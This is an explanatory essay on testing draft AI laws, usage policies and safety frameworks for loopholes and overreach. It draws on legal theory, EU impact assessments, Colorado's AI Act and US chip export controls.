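# How to test AI laws and company AI policies for loopholes and overreach before adoption

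## How a rule fails when it is read in bad faith or with too much zeal

Governments and AI companies now write many rules about artificial intelligence, including statutes, the terms on which customers may use a model, and promises about how a company will handle dangerous capabilities. Once a rule is adopted, someone may find a way around its wording or apply it to people and activities its drafters never had in mind. Testing a draft means looking for both faults while the text is still easy to change.

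An invented clause makes the faults easier to see:

> A company whose chatbot has more than 100,000 monthly users may not let the chatbot give medical advice unless a licensed doctor has approved the answer. This section does not apply to general wellness information.

The drafters want to prevent the harm done when a chatbot recommends the wrong drug or dose. But a company with 270,000 users that doesn't want to pay for doctors could stay within the clause's wording without making patients any safer. It could run the same model under three brand names with 90,000 users each, so that no chatbot reaches the threshold. It could print "general wellness information" above its answers about insulin. Or it could hire one doctor to approve answers in batches of several thousand, since the clause doesn't require the doctor to read them.

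People who aren't trying to cheat can also do harm by applying the same clause too broadly. Suppose a user tells a more careful company's chatbot that he has chest pain and a numb left arm. "Call an ambulance" is medical advice on any ordinary understanding, so the company's lawyers have the chatbot hold the message back until a doctor has approved it. That delay could kill the person the drafters meant to protect. A regulator might also pursue a company whose chatbot translated a hospital's discharge instructions into Polish, and a filter that blocks every answer containing the word "dose" would shut out a nursing student revising for an exam.

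A *bad-faith reader* looks for a reading that satisfies a rule's words while defeating its purpose. Such a reading exposes a *loophole*, which is conduct that the drafters meant the rule to cover but its words permit. An *overzealous reader* applies a rule to conduct its drafters did not mean it to cover, which is called *overreach*. This reader may be an enforcer, a litigant, a cautious company or an automated filter.

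### Stephen's reader and Holmes's bad man

The best-known statement of the bad-faith test comes from *In re Castioni*, an extradition case heard in November 1890 by the Queen's Bench Division of the English High Court. Castioni had shot a man named Rossi during an armed rising in Bellinzona, and Switzerland sought his extradition for murder. The Extradition Act barred surrender for an offence "of a political character", and the judges had to decide what that phrase covered.

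The exemption for political crimes could be read too widely or too narrowly. Mr Justice Hawkins rejected a reading that would protect anyone who killed during a rising, including a man who used the confusion to act on a private grudge. Mr Justice Denman rejected a narrower one that would cover only violence that was wise or necessary for the cause. Hawkins adopted a definition from a book by the third judge, James Fitzjames Stephen, under which the exemption covers crimes that were "incidental to and formed a part of political disturbances". The court freed Castioni.

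Stephen, who had drafted Acts of Parliament himself, explained in a very short judgment why such phrases need care. He observed that people "continually try to misunderstand" statutes, so a drafter must reach, if possible, a degree of precision that "a person reading in bad faith cannot misunderstand". He thought it better still if that person cannot even pretend to misunderstand. This last point matters because the company with three brand names understands the chatbot clause, and its lawyers need only an argument plausible enough to make seriously.

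In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told his audience that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else must look at it as a "bad man" does, who cares only about the material consequences that this knowledge lets him predict. The bad man has no interest in axioms and wants to know what the courts are likely to do in fact. To him, a fine for doing something looks much like a tax on doing it. Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He called the law the "external deposit of our moral life" and asked his listeners to set morals aside only while they learned the subject.

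Holmes was advising students, not drafters, but drafters can use his bad man to find faults that Stephen's reader, who studies the words, would miss. The bad man cares about what will happen to him. If the chatbot clause carried a fine of $5,000 a year, he would not need a loophole, because he could pay the fine as a running cost. If courts reliably treated the three brand names as one company, he would drop the scheme even if it fit the text.

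### Creative compliance

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied professionals who are paid well to read rules this way. McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators to describe *creative compliance*, which means meeting the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it. Unlike a tax evader who hides cash, a creative complier has a legal argument in his defence, and if a court rejects it, he loses on a point of law without being branded a fraud.

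According to McBarnet, such readers look for gaps ("where does it say I can't do that?"), express exemptions, and rigid definitions or thresholds. The chatbot clause has all of these.

In one of her examples, British financial firms paid bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance, a contribution due on wages. The government extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Employers then switched to fine wine, which has a clear cash value but isn't traded on a recognised exchange. The change in the law was a *patch*, an amendment written to close one known loophole, and employers could tell from its wording which kinds of payment were still exempt.

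In a second example, British companies arranged their shareholdings to avoid a legal definition. A parent company had to include the debts and losses of its subsidiaries in its accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. So A would take half the shares and A's bank the other half, and each would appoint half the directors, but A's directors had two votes to the bank's one. A could then run B without meeting either test, and kept B's debts out of its own accounts. In 1989 Parliament replaced the definition with deliberately broad language about who actually exercised control. Advisers responded with the deadlocked joint venture, split fifty-fifty between two companies, and argued that neither company "actually exercised" control over it.

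Broad wording also caused problems. An accounting standard that required companies to report the substance of a transaction took nine years and four drafts, amid complaints that it was too vague. Companies asked for guidance on what it meant, and some then treated the worked examples in the guidance as new rules to work around. The panel that policed company accounts could override literal compliance where the result was misleading, but by 2001 it had never used its power that way. Its members had reason to hesitate, because companies can easily accuse a regulator who enforces a broad principle of "creative control", meaning that the regulator reads the rule with too much zeal.

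McBarnet calls creative compliance pervasive among leading companies, but her paper gives only examples from tax and accounting, with no figures on how common it is. The conditions she names for it are motive, money and know-how, and large AI developers have all three.

### Why closing one gap tends to open another

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why no drafter can write a rule that fits every case. A rule generalises by using a feature that is easier to check in place of what its drafters care about. For example, drafters who want responsible drivers might set a minimum age of sixteen. This rule is *over-inclusive* because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully, and *under-inclusive* because it lets reckless forty-year-olds drive. Raising the age to eighteen would keep more reckless teenagers off the road, but also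 more careful ones, and lowering it would have the opposite effects. No minimum age removes both errors, because age is only a proxy for responsibility.

When a rule's wording misses cases the rule was meant to cover, the gap becomes a loophole once someone deliberately uses it. A company can quite easily keep its user count at 90,000 to stay below a threshold, whereas nobody can make themselves older to reach the legal driving age.

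Schauer argues against leaving these misfits to the good sense of officials, because an official who sets a rule aside whenever following it wouldn't serve its purpose treats it as only a rule of thumb. A binding rule gives officials a reason to follow it even when doing so leads to the wrong result, so having binding rules means accepting some misfits.

Officials also treat the two errors differently when they step in. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a sign reading "No dogs allowed". Admitting a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and excluding bears and pigs broadens it. Narrowing seems a smaller assertion of authority than broadening, although Schauer warns that this impression depends on which kind of official mistake one fears more. If judges share the impression, they will correct overreach more willingly than they close loopholes, which gives a drafter some reason to look for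 loopholes first. But judges can correct only the overreach that reaches a court, and the company that holds back the ambulance message sues nobody, so its caution may never come to light.

Repairs to the chatbot clause involve the same tradeoff between loopholes and overreach. Changing "medical advice" to "any information about health" prevents companies from using the wellness label to avoid the clause, but it also means that a recipe for diabetics needs a doctor's approval. An exemption for "emergency guidance" would allow the ambulance message, but a company could then avoid the clause by renaming its symptom checker "emergency guidance".

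This trade-off holds only while drafters keep the same stand-in and shift its boundary. A closer stand-in can reduce both errors at once. For example, a clause covering any answer that "recommends a drug, a dose or a diagnosis to a particular user" would cover the insulin answers whatever they were labelled. It would not cover "call an ambulance" unless the chatbot added that the pain might be a heart attack. The clause would still not address the three brand names.

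Stand-ins also become less reliable over time. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, traces such failures to incautious drafting and unforeseen technical developments. In AI, the regulated companies add to the pressure. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how companies now organise entire development pipelines around standardised tests and safety audits, and argues that a measure degrades once developers optimise for it. The usual response is to build a better test, which treats each failure as an isolated technical fault, much as the British government treated payment in shares before payment in wine appeared.

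### Rules, standards and the price of precision

Drafters who cannot find the right number may leave the number out. In legal theory, a *rule* fixes the test in advance, with a figure or a list, while a *standard* leaves the test to later judgement. "The company must take reasonable care that its chatbot does not harm users who ask about their health" is a standard. A company cannot avoid this duty by splitting the service into three brands, but it also cannot be sure how many answers one doctor may approve in an hour until a regulator or a court has decided.

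Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for the people who must interpret them before acting and for the adjudicator who applies them to past conduct. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out at little cost how it applies to their plans. A rule therefore seems worth the cost of writing when many companies face the same question repeatedly, while a standard seems better suited to a few dissimilar cases.

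Kaplow also separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the choice of how detailed to make it. A rule may be a single number or forty pages of tables, and a standard may be one phrase or a long list of factors. Part of the poor fit that people blame on the use of rules comes from how simple those rules are.

Making a rule more exact does not always make it better. *On the Cult of Precision Underpinning Legalese* (Keating, 2019) criticizes drafters who take Stephen's advice too far. A person who gives the time as 3 minutes and 23 seconds past four, when it is really five to four, is precise but wrong. Keating's legal example is *Arnold v Britton* (2015), which concerned a 99-year lease with a maintenance charge of £90 in the first year, rising by ten per cent a year. At that rate, the charge passes £1 million before the lease ends. The Supreme Court of the United Kingdom enforced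 the clause as written. Even a bad-faith reader could not misunderstand the clause, but it was presumably nothing like the bargain the tenant had in mind.

Keating proposes printing the charge for every year in a schedule, so that the tenant sees the last figure before signing. This method is as useful for testing a draft as for writing one. His argument fits contracts best, where the parties can still walk away, and he accepts that precise intentions need equally precise drafting.

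For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with standards, which it calls principles, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. A principle might require that systems be "safe and secure"; the matching rule would prescribe a particular protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. The advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The paper accepts that relying more on rules might be preferable if those assumptions fail.

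They also want close oversight and urgent work to build regulators' capacity, and their advice depends heavily on both. The British accounting panel had broad powers but was reluctant to use them. An equally reluctant AI regulator would leave a bad-faith reader more room under a principle than under a clumsy threshold.

### Laws, usage policies and safety frameworks

How much room a reader has to interpret a rule also depends on the document. A *usage policy* is a company's rules on what customers may do with its AI. A *safety framework* is a company's published commitments on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Both can contain sentences worded like those in a statute, but different people read and act on them.

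| | Law | Usage policy | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Legislature, often with a regulator filling in detail | The company | The company |
| Whose conduct it governs | Companies, public bodies, individuals | Customers and users | The company itself |
| Who interprets it | Regulators first, courts in the end | Company staff and automated filters | Company staff and leadership |
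| Who enforces it | Regulators, prosecutors, sometimes private litigants | The company, by refusing requests or closing accounts | The company, unless a law or contract gives outsiders a role |
| Who amends it | Legislature, usually slowly | The company, often quickly | The company, on its own timetable |

The likely bad-faith reader of a law is a regulated company with good lawyers, and a loophole may stay open for years because only the legislature can close it. With a usage policy, that reader is a customer, and the AI company can rewrite the policy within days, so loopholes matter somewhat less. Overreach matters more, because a filter may apply one badly chosen phrase to millions of conversations, and no independent judge is there to make exceptions for cases the rule was never meant to cover.

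A company writes, interprets and enforces its own safety framework. The person with the most to gain from a strained reading may be an executive who has a launch date to meet and can also amend the text. Stephen's test still applies, but the drafters have to treat their own employer as the bad-faith reader.

### The order of the work

A good first step for drafters is to run the checks that governments already use, such as *impact assessment*, an official study of a proposal's options, costs, benefits and side effects. Next, they can read the definitions, thresholds and exemptions closely for loopholes, then compare the draft with earlier AI rules that people stretched or over-applied. After that, they can forecast what companies and enforcers will actually do under the draft.

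Drafters can then hold a *trial application*, in which the people who will use the draft apply it to real cases. A *red team* is a group of people or programs assigned to attack the draft as an adversary would. It is best to bring one in after the obvious faults have been removed, so that it doesn't spend its time rediscovering them. AI systems can widen the search for faults. Usage policies and safety frameworks need versions of these exercises suited to their own readers. Repairs come last, whether the drafters choose a *safe harbour*, which protects anyone who takes specified steps from liability, or a clause against avoidance schemes. Because each repair adds new wording, someone has to read that in bad faith too.

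## What legislative scrutiny and impact assessment already check

Before a bill becomes law, different official bodies check whether it is legally sound, whether it would give ministers too much power, what it would cost, and whether people could comply with it. Hardly any check how a bad-faith reader could get around the text or how an overzealous one could stretch it. The existing checks are still useful to drafters because some of them happen to reveal loopholes and overreach.

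### Drafters, committees and advisers

In Britain, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, a team of specialist lawyers, writes the government's bills. A department sends its instructions, and the drafter asks what the department wants to change, whether the proposed words would do it, and how they fit with existing statutes. A good drafter would probably notice that the chatbot clause counts users per chatbot rather than per company. But these exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which possible loopholes the drafter and department considered. Drafters also can't settle policy questions that the department has left open.

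The government publishes some bills in draft so that a parliamentary committee can take evidence before the formal bill is introduced. In this *pre-legislative scrutiny*, the committee asks whether the policy makes sense and whether the draft would carry it out. The committee depends heavily on its witnesses, who are much more useful for finding overreach than loopholes, because a hospital that fears losing its translated discharge instructions will say so, while a company that has found it can avoid the law by splitting its users among three brands has every reason not to mention it.

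The House of Lords has a committee that reads bills for clauses letting ministers make law by regulation. It asks whether each power is appropriate and whether Parliament would have enough control over its use. If the chatbot clause let a minister redefine "medical advice", the committee would ask why, which is a useful check on executive overreach. But the same power is also the quickest way to close a loophole once companies have found it. If the drafter removes the power, the loophole may stay open until Parliament has time for another bill.

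The Dutch Council of State examines more closely how a law will work in practice. Its Advisory Division is the last independent adviser to see a bill before it goes to parliament. Under the October 2022 *Assessment Framework of the Advisory Division of the Council of State*, the division takes the political choices behind a bill as given, and its advice is not binding. It asks what the bill presupposes about people's behaviour, whether citizens and small businesses will find it "doable", and what happens to those who make minor mistakes through inattention. It also checks whether the enforcing authorities and the courts think they could apply the text, and whether anyone has tested it in focus groups or simulations. The division judges whether the ministry has answered these questions convincingly, rather than answering them itself.

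These questions are designed for a citizen who is honest but overburdened. The framework has no question about someone who understands the law perfectly and wants to escape it. This focus is defensible for a law on benefits, where a family can lose its income over a missed form, but it is less suited to a law aimed at companies with large legal departments.

The division is better equipped to deal with overreach. It asks whether an authority needs the power to depart from a rule that would have undesired effects, for instance through a hardship clause. A regulator with that power could exempt the company that translated the discharge instructions into Polish, but it could not help the man with chest pain, because no authority makes the decision in his case.

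### How an impact assessment works

An impact assessment usually begins before there is a legal text. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, follows the standard steps. Officials define the problem and its causes, explain why the EU rather than its member states should act, and set objectives. They describe what would happen without a new law (the baseline) and compare several options with it.

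For the AI Act there were five options:

- a voluntary label;
- separate rules for particular sectors;
- mandatory requirements for "high-risk" applications;
- the same requirements, with voluntary codes of conduct for other applications;
- mandatory requirements for all AI.

Officials then estimated the effects on businesses, public authorities, safety, fundamental rights and the environment, picked a preferred option and said how they would monitor the results. They could draw on responses from more than 1,250 stakeholders to an earlier policy paper, and on a pilot in which over 350 organisations tried out a voluntary checklist based on a set of ethics guidelines. The pilot resembled a trial application, but it did not test the clauses of a law.

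The officials who write an impact assessment generally want their proposal to succeed, so the European Commission has a Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check the draft. The Commission says the Board has nine full-time members: a director-general as chair, four other senior officials and four outside experts. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. A negative opinion stops the proposal until the department revises and resubmits the assessment. After two negative opinions, only a designated vice-president can put the proposal to the full Commission, which may still decide to go ahead.

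### The Board's opinions on AI laws

Officials submitted their impact assessment of the AI Act to the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board in November 2020, and the Board gave it a negative opinion after a meeting on 16 December. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), which contains both of the Board's opinions on the Act, lists the defects. The draft did not make clear how the Act would work alongside planned liability rules, how much regulated companies would pay, or whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market. It also focused on the legal form of the options and gave too little detail on their content.

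In its detailed comments, the Board asked officials to justify their choice of four practices to prohibit and to substantiate the definition and list of high-risk systems. It also told them to say what success would look like.

The department rewrote the assessment and sent it back in February 2021. In a positive opinion dated 22 March, the Board noted "significant improvements" and let the proposal proceed. Its remaining complaint was that the assessment neither justified its cost figures nor gave their sources. The European Commission attached the estimates to the opinion:

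| Cost or benefit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Businesses: meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 per application at the start, then €5,000–8,000 in recurring costs |
| Businesses: verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 per application, plus audits of quality management at €1,000–2,000 a day |
| Public authorities | 1–25 full-time staff in each member state and 5 at EU level |
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Not quantifiable |
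| Higher trust and legal certainty | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake of AI | Not directly quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Not quantifiable |

A loophole would hardly show up in this table. The table puts no figure on the benefits, and officials were right not to invent a price for a violated right. But if a third of the companies with high-risk systems found a way out of the category, the lost benefits would not appear in the table, while the total cost to business would fall, so evasion would look like a saving. Overreach would be nearly as hard to see, because the table prices a single application and doesn't estimate how many companies would comply out of caution even though the law did not cover them.

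The Board did not ask in either opinion about providers who want to avoid the high-risk category or authorities that might stretch it. It came closest in December 2020, when it asked how high risks could be "reliably identified" and how a list of high-risk products that keeps changing fits with legal certainty. But the obstacles it named were the complexity, continuous adaptation and unpredictability of AI systems, which would make high risks hard to identify even for an honest provider.

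In the Board's defence, its job is to review the evidence for a proposal, and others are mostly responsible for the wording of the clauses. It also sent the department unpublished technical comments, which may have mentioned one or both faults.

The Board was a good critic on the questions it did ask. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that when the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, its staff accepted that several compliance costs could be higher than the original assessment had estimated. The Board had asked for the sources of those estimates more than four years earlier.

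The Board was even harsher on the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposal to build up Europe's computing infrastructure and reduce its reliance on foreign cloud companies. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) contains two negative opinions, one from a meeting in January 2026 and one on a revised assessment submitted in February, followed by a positive opinion on a third version submitted on 30 April. The Board called its second opinion final "as a rule", but said the department could still seek political guidance on whether to continue.

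In its first opinion, the Board called the ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible" and asked for a fuller analysis of "unintended consequences", including for cybersecurity. In the second, it asked how officials would establish that open-source software was as good as a proprietary product, and who would do it. In the third, it asked why the threshold for dependency on a foreign country was 50%.

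These are much closer to the questions a drafter needs. Asking who will apply a vague test is a good way to find out how far someone might stretch it. But the Board asked only for the reasons behind the threshold figure, not how a bad-faith reader could arrange a supply chain to come out at 49%. McBarnet's British companies designed their exact half-shares around a threshold of this kind.

### When the Commission skips the assessment

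When a proposal goes ahead without an impact assessment, the Commission does not have to answer even these questions. Its Better Regulation rules call for assessments and public consultation but allow exceptions in urgent cases, without defining urgency. Civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, about proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy that the Commission had rushed out without assessments.

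The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) contains the Commission's defence that the rules are a set of tools and not binding law, that its departments should apply them proportionately, and that it had gathered the relevant evidence anyway. This defence has some merit. A government sometimes has to act before a long study could be finished, and farmers were protesting across Europe when the Commission changed the farm rules.

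The Ombudsman still found maladministration. Her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which closed the three cases on 23 June 2026, objects that the Commission had treated things as different as protests, geopolitical trends and the changing priorities of its own leaders as urgent. On that reading, any situation could count as urgent if the leadership said so. Other departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal.

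The Ombudsman had, in effect, found a loophole in the lawmaking rules. The Commission has since promised to record and explain each exemption, and in April 2026 it listed the factors it would consider in judging urgency. One of these, a "political context creating a need for urgent action", seems broad enough to cover all three proposals she had criticised.

Her decision did not cover the AI omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The Commission gave a different reason for not doing a separate impact assessment of the omnibus, saying that the amendments were "technical in nature". According to Niestadt, they would postpone the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and drop companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Providers would also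 no longer have to enter a system in an EU database if they judged it exempt from the high-risk category because it performs only a narrow or procedural task.

The proposal received some scrutiny. The Commission ran a four-week call for evidence, consulted smaller companies, and published a staff paper estimating savings of up to €429.5 million a year, of which €222.75 million would come from the change to staff training. It also faced a deadline, because the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

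*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) argues in reply that officials counted savings but almost no costs, and did not compare the amendments with any alternative, even leaving the law unchanged. Its best example, ending registration, involves the least money. Each company would save €100, for a total of €148,500 a year, which implies 1,485 companies. The registration database would have shown regulators and the public which providers had exempted themselves. Without it, regulators would have to find those companies some other way, and the staff paper does not estimate the cost of doing so.

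A full assessment would have made officials compare the saving with the lost oversight. It is less certain, given what the Board asked about the original Act, that they would also have asked which providers might abuse an exemption nobody can see.

### Colorado's AI Act

American legislators rely on analyses written by staff. In California, committee staff summarise current law, the proposed change and the arguments on each side. Congress and many states also get an estimate of what a bill would cost the government. Colorado calls this estimate a *fiscal note*, and its notes on the AI Act it passed in 2024 are unusually revealing about both kinds of reader.

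The act aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. It placed duties on *developers*, who make such systems, and *deployers*, who use them. Colorado Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan analysts, assumed in their April *Fiscal Note* (2024) that both groups "will abide by the law", so the courts would need no extra money. They repeated the assumption in their May *Revised Fiscal Note* (2024) and used the same sentence two years later for the bill that replaced the act.

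Assuming compliance is a reasonable convention for budgeting, since nobody can count the violations of a law that is not yet in force, and the analysts acknowledged that they could not estimate the income from penalties. But a forecast that assumes obedience does not account for Holmes's bad man, so its low estimate of court cases is not evidence that companies will comply.

The fiscal notes did reveal one overly broad reading of the act, though too late to help. According to the *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), Colorado's Judicial Department assumed that the act covered any work completed in an electronic system and not by a human, and so would need $673,957 and the equivalent of 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly for its probation service. The analysts thought that the act defined an AI system more narrowly, and allowed none of these costs.

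They may well have been right about what the legislature meant. Still, the Judicial Department, which runs the state's courts, had shown how broadly a cautious reader might interpret the definition and had estimated what that would cost. This note came out in August 2024, three months after the bill became law. The May version lists the department among the offices the analysts contacted but does not mention its interpretation.

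The analysts' assumption about the act's scope did not hold for long either. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) explains that they had expected the act to apply to none of the state's existing computer systems, because most of those systems followed rules that people had programmed. Software companies then built generative AI into many of their ordinary products. This brought more of the state's software under the act without any change to its text, and state officials had to start cataloguing these products and assessing their risks.

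Other doubts were public before the act became law. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the bill took 37 days from its introduction on 10 April to Governor Jared Polis's signature on 17 May. Polis signed it "with reservations". In a letter quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), he objected that laws against discrimination usually prohibit discriminatory conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". By contrast, the attorney general's office, which would enforce the act, had testified that the bill had too few guardrails, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Polis wanted legislators and companies to fix the text before the duties began in February 2026.

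They found this hard to do. A year before that date, the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the disputes by how likely the parties were to settle them. Industry and public interest groups seemed able to agree on clarifying which "consequential decisions" the act covered and on reworking its list of exemptions. They firmly disagreed about the duty of care, the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, and the term "substantial factor", which helped to determine how large a part an AI system had to play in a decision for the act to apply. These are largely the definitions, thresholds and exemptions that McBarnet's professional readers would examine first. The task force made no substantive recommendation on the hardest of them.

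In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it required companies to prevent disparities they did not intend. Polis had raised the point about intent as a policy objection when he signed the act. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

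The replacement moved even faster than the original. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 1 May 2026 and that the governor signed it on 14 May. The analysts marked their first *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) as preliminary "due to time constraints". A day later, JBC Staff (2026), who advise the Senate's appropriations committee, reported that the bill needed $46,190, not $100,403. That answered the committee's question of how much money to set aside.

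The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has materially influenced a decision about them, and to let them correct the data and ask for a human review. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the law narrower than the 2024 act, which never took effect.

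People still disagree about how far the law reaches, even with its narrower wording. The attorney general's department published draft rules in October 2026, and Crenshaw (2026) responded in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents the businesses that would have to comply. Crenshaw wanted the department to narrow its presumption about when a system "materially influences" a decision. The task force had got stuck on an earlier form of this question. Crenshaw also complained that the department had published no figures on compliance costs.

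The department had tried to reassure companies by saying that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. Crenshaw rightly pointed out that such a statement doesn't bind the department later. A cautious company's lawyers can't rely on it, so it does little to prevent overreach. Holmes's bad man can also use it to work out which violations are likely to bring little or no penalty.

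## Finding the loopholes in a draft: definitions, thresholds, exemptions and self-assessment

Official reviewers rarely read a draft as an evader would, so its drafters need to do that themselves, one clause at a time. McBarnet's professional readers looked for gaps, exemptions and rigid definitions or thresholds. AI laws often have another weak point, in clauses that let a company decide whether a rule applies to it, because the company usually knows far more about its system than the regulator does. Each kind of clause has a question worth asking:

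- Definitions: could a company change its duties by renaming a product, or by moving work to another company, while carrying on as before?
- Thresholds: what is the cheapest way to stay below the number, and how much of the danger would remain?
- Exemptions: what event ends the exemption, and who controls that event?
- Self-assessment: if a company judges itself wrongly, who would find out?

A reviewer who finds a loophole should describe a plan that somebody could carry out to exploit it, with a rough cost. "Run the chatbot under three brand names to stay under the threshold, for the cost of two more websites" gives the drafter something specific to fix, which "The threshold may be open to gaming" does not. The drafter can also use the cost to judge whether Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid penalties, would bother. If dodging a clause costs more than obeying it, the drafter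 can probably leave it alone.

### Definitions

US controls on AI chips show how the definition of a foreign buyer can open or close a loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricts exports of advanced chips to China. If the restriction covered only buyers located in China, a Chinese company could order the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for sales to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, wherever the subsidiary operates.

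That definition became uncertain even though no one had challenged it. In January 2025 BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restated some of its earlier guidance. Four months later, under a new administration, it announced that it would not enforce the scheme. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the resulting doubt about which parts of the older guidance still applied. BIS settled the question about subsidiaries only on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that the 2023 requirement remained in force. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the confirmation as resolving an ambiguity that the rollback had created. Drafters should therefore check what happens to each definition if the documents around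 it change.

A newer rule has a definition that looks easier to exploit. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence when an overseas data centre supplies a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social networks use, but the same chips can train a language model. A Chinese social media company could train a large language model that also helps to choose videos, then argue that the whole project is a recommender system and needs no licence.

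The rule is too new for anyone to know whether companies will try this. BIS gave a sensible reason for the exception, which is that recommending products doesn't threaten national security the way advanced models might. But that reason is about what a model can do, while the exception depends on how a company uses it.

The same document shows how a definition can block a bad-faith reading. Under an executive order, US agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", so BIS restricts computing for "advanced SI models". Because many people use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human, a company could have argued that no such machine exists yet and that the restriction therefore covers nothing. A footnote rules out that argument by equating "Super Intelligence" with "artificial intelligence".

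### Thresholds: the limits on chip exports

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. A manufacturer could avoid the restriction by staying within either limit. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that had the same processing power but exchanged data more slowly.

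Nvidia acted openly, and a regulator who publishes a limit should expect companies to design products to fit it. Sometimes the regulator wants them to. If the slower chip had been of little use for training advanced models, the rule would have worked as intended. BIS evidently thought the chips it still allowed were too useful, because in October 2023 it replaced the test with one that didn't depend on connection speed. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS presented the new package as closing loopholes in the year-old rules, and that the press expected further updates at least annually.

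A drafter could have found this loophole by looking for the word "and". When a rule applies only if two conditions are met, people trying to evade it will avoid whichever condition is easier to avoid. Replacing "and" with "or" would close the loophole but would also cover chips that exceed just one limit, including some that pose little danger.

### Renting the chips instead of buying them

The chip limits had another gap, because they restricted where chips could be sent but not who could use them. A Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there over the internet, without importing any chips.

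BIS had already considered remote users by January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on a group of less restricted chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would judge applications to send Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that they would refuse them. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter had to confirm that no banned user would get access to the chips, even remotely, and the importer had to vet its own customers. But these conditions applied to chips going to China, so they didn't cover chips that a company rented in Malaysia.

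In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined capacity.

BIS had clearly considered how companies might respond. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones taken together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips between neighbouring buildings. It also covers a data centre that acquires Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Because an exporter might prefer not to know who the customers are, BIS requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' ownership.

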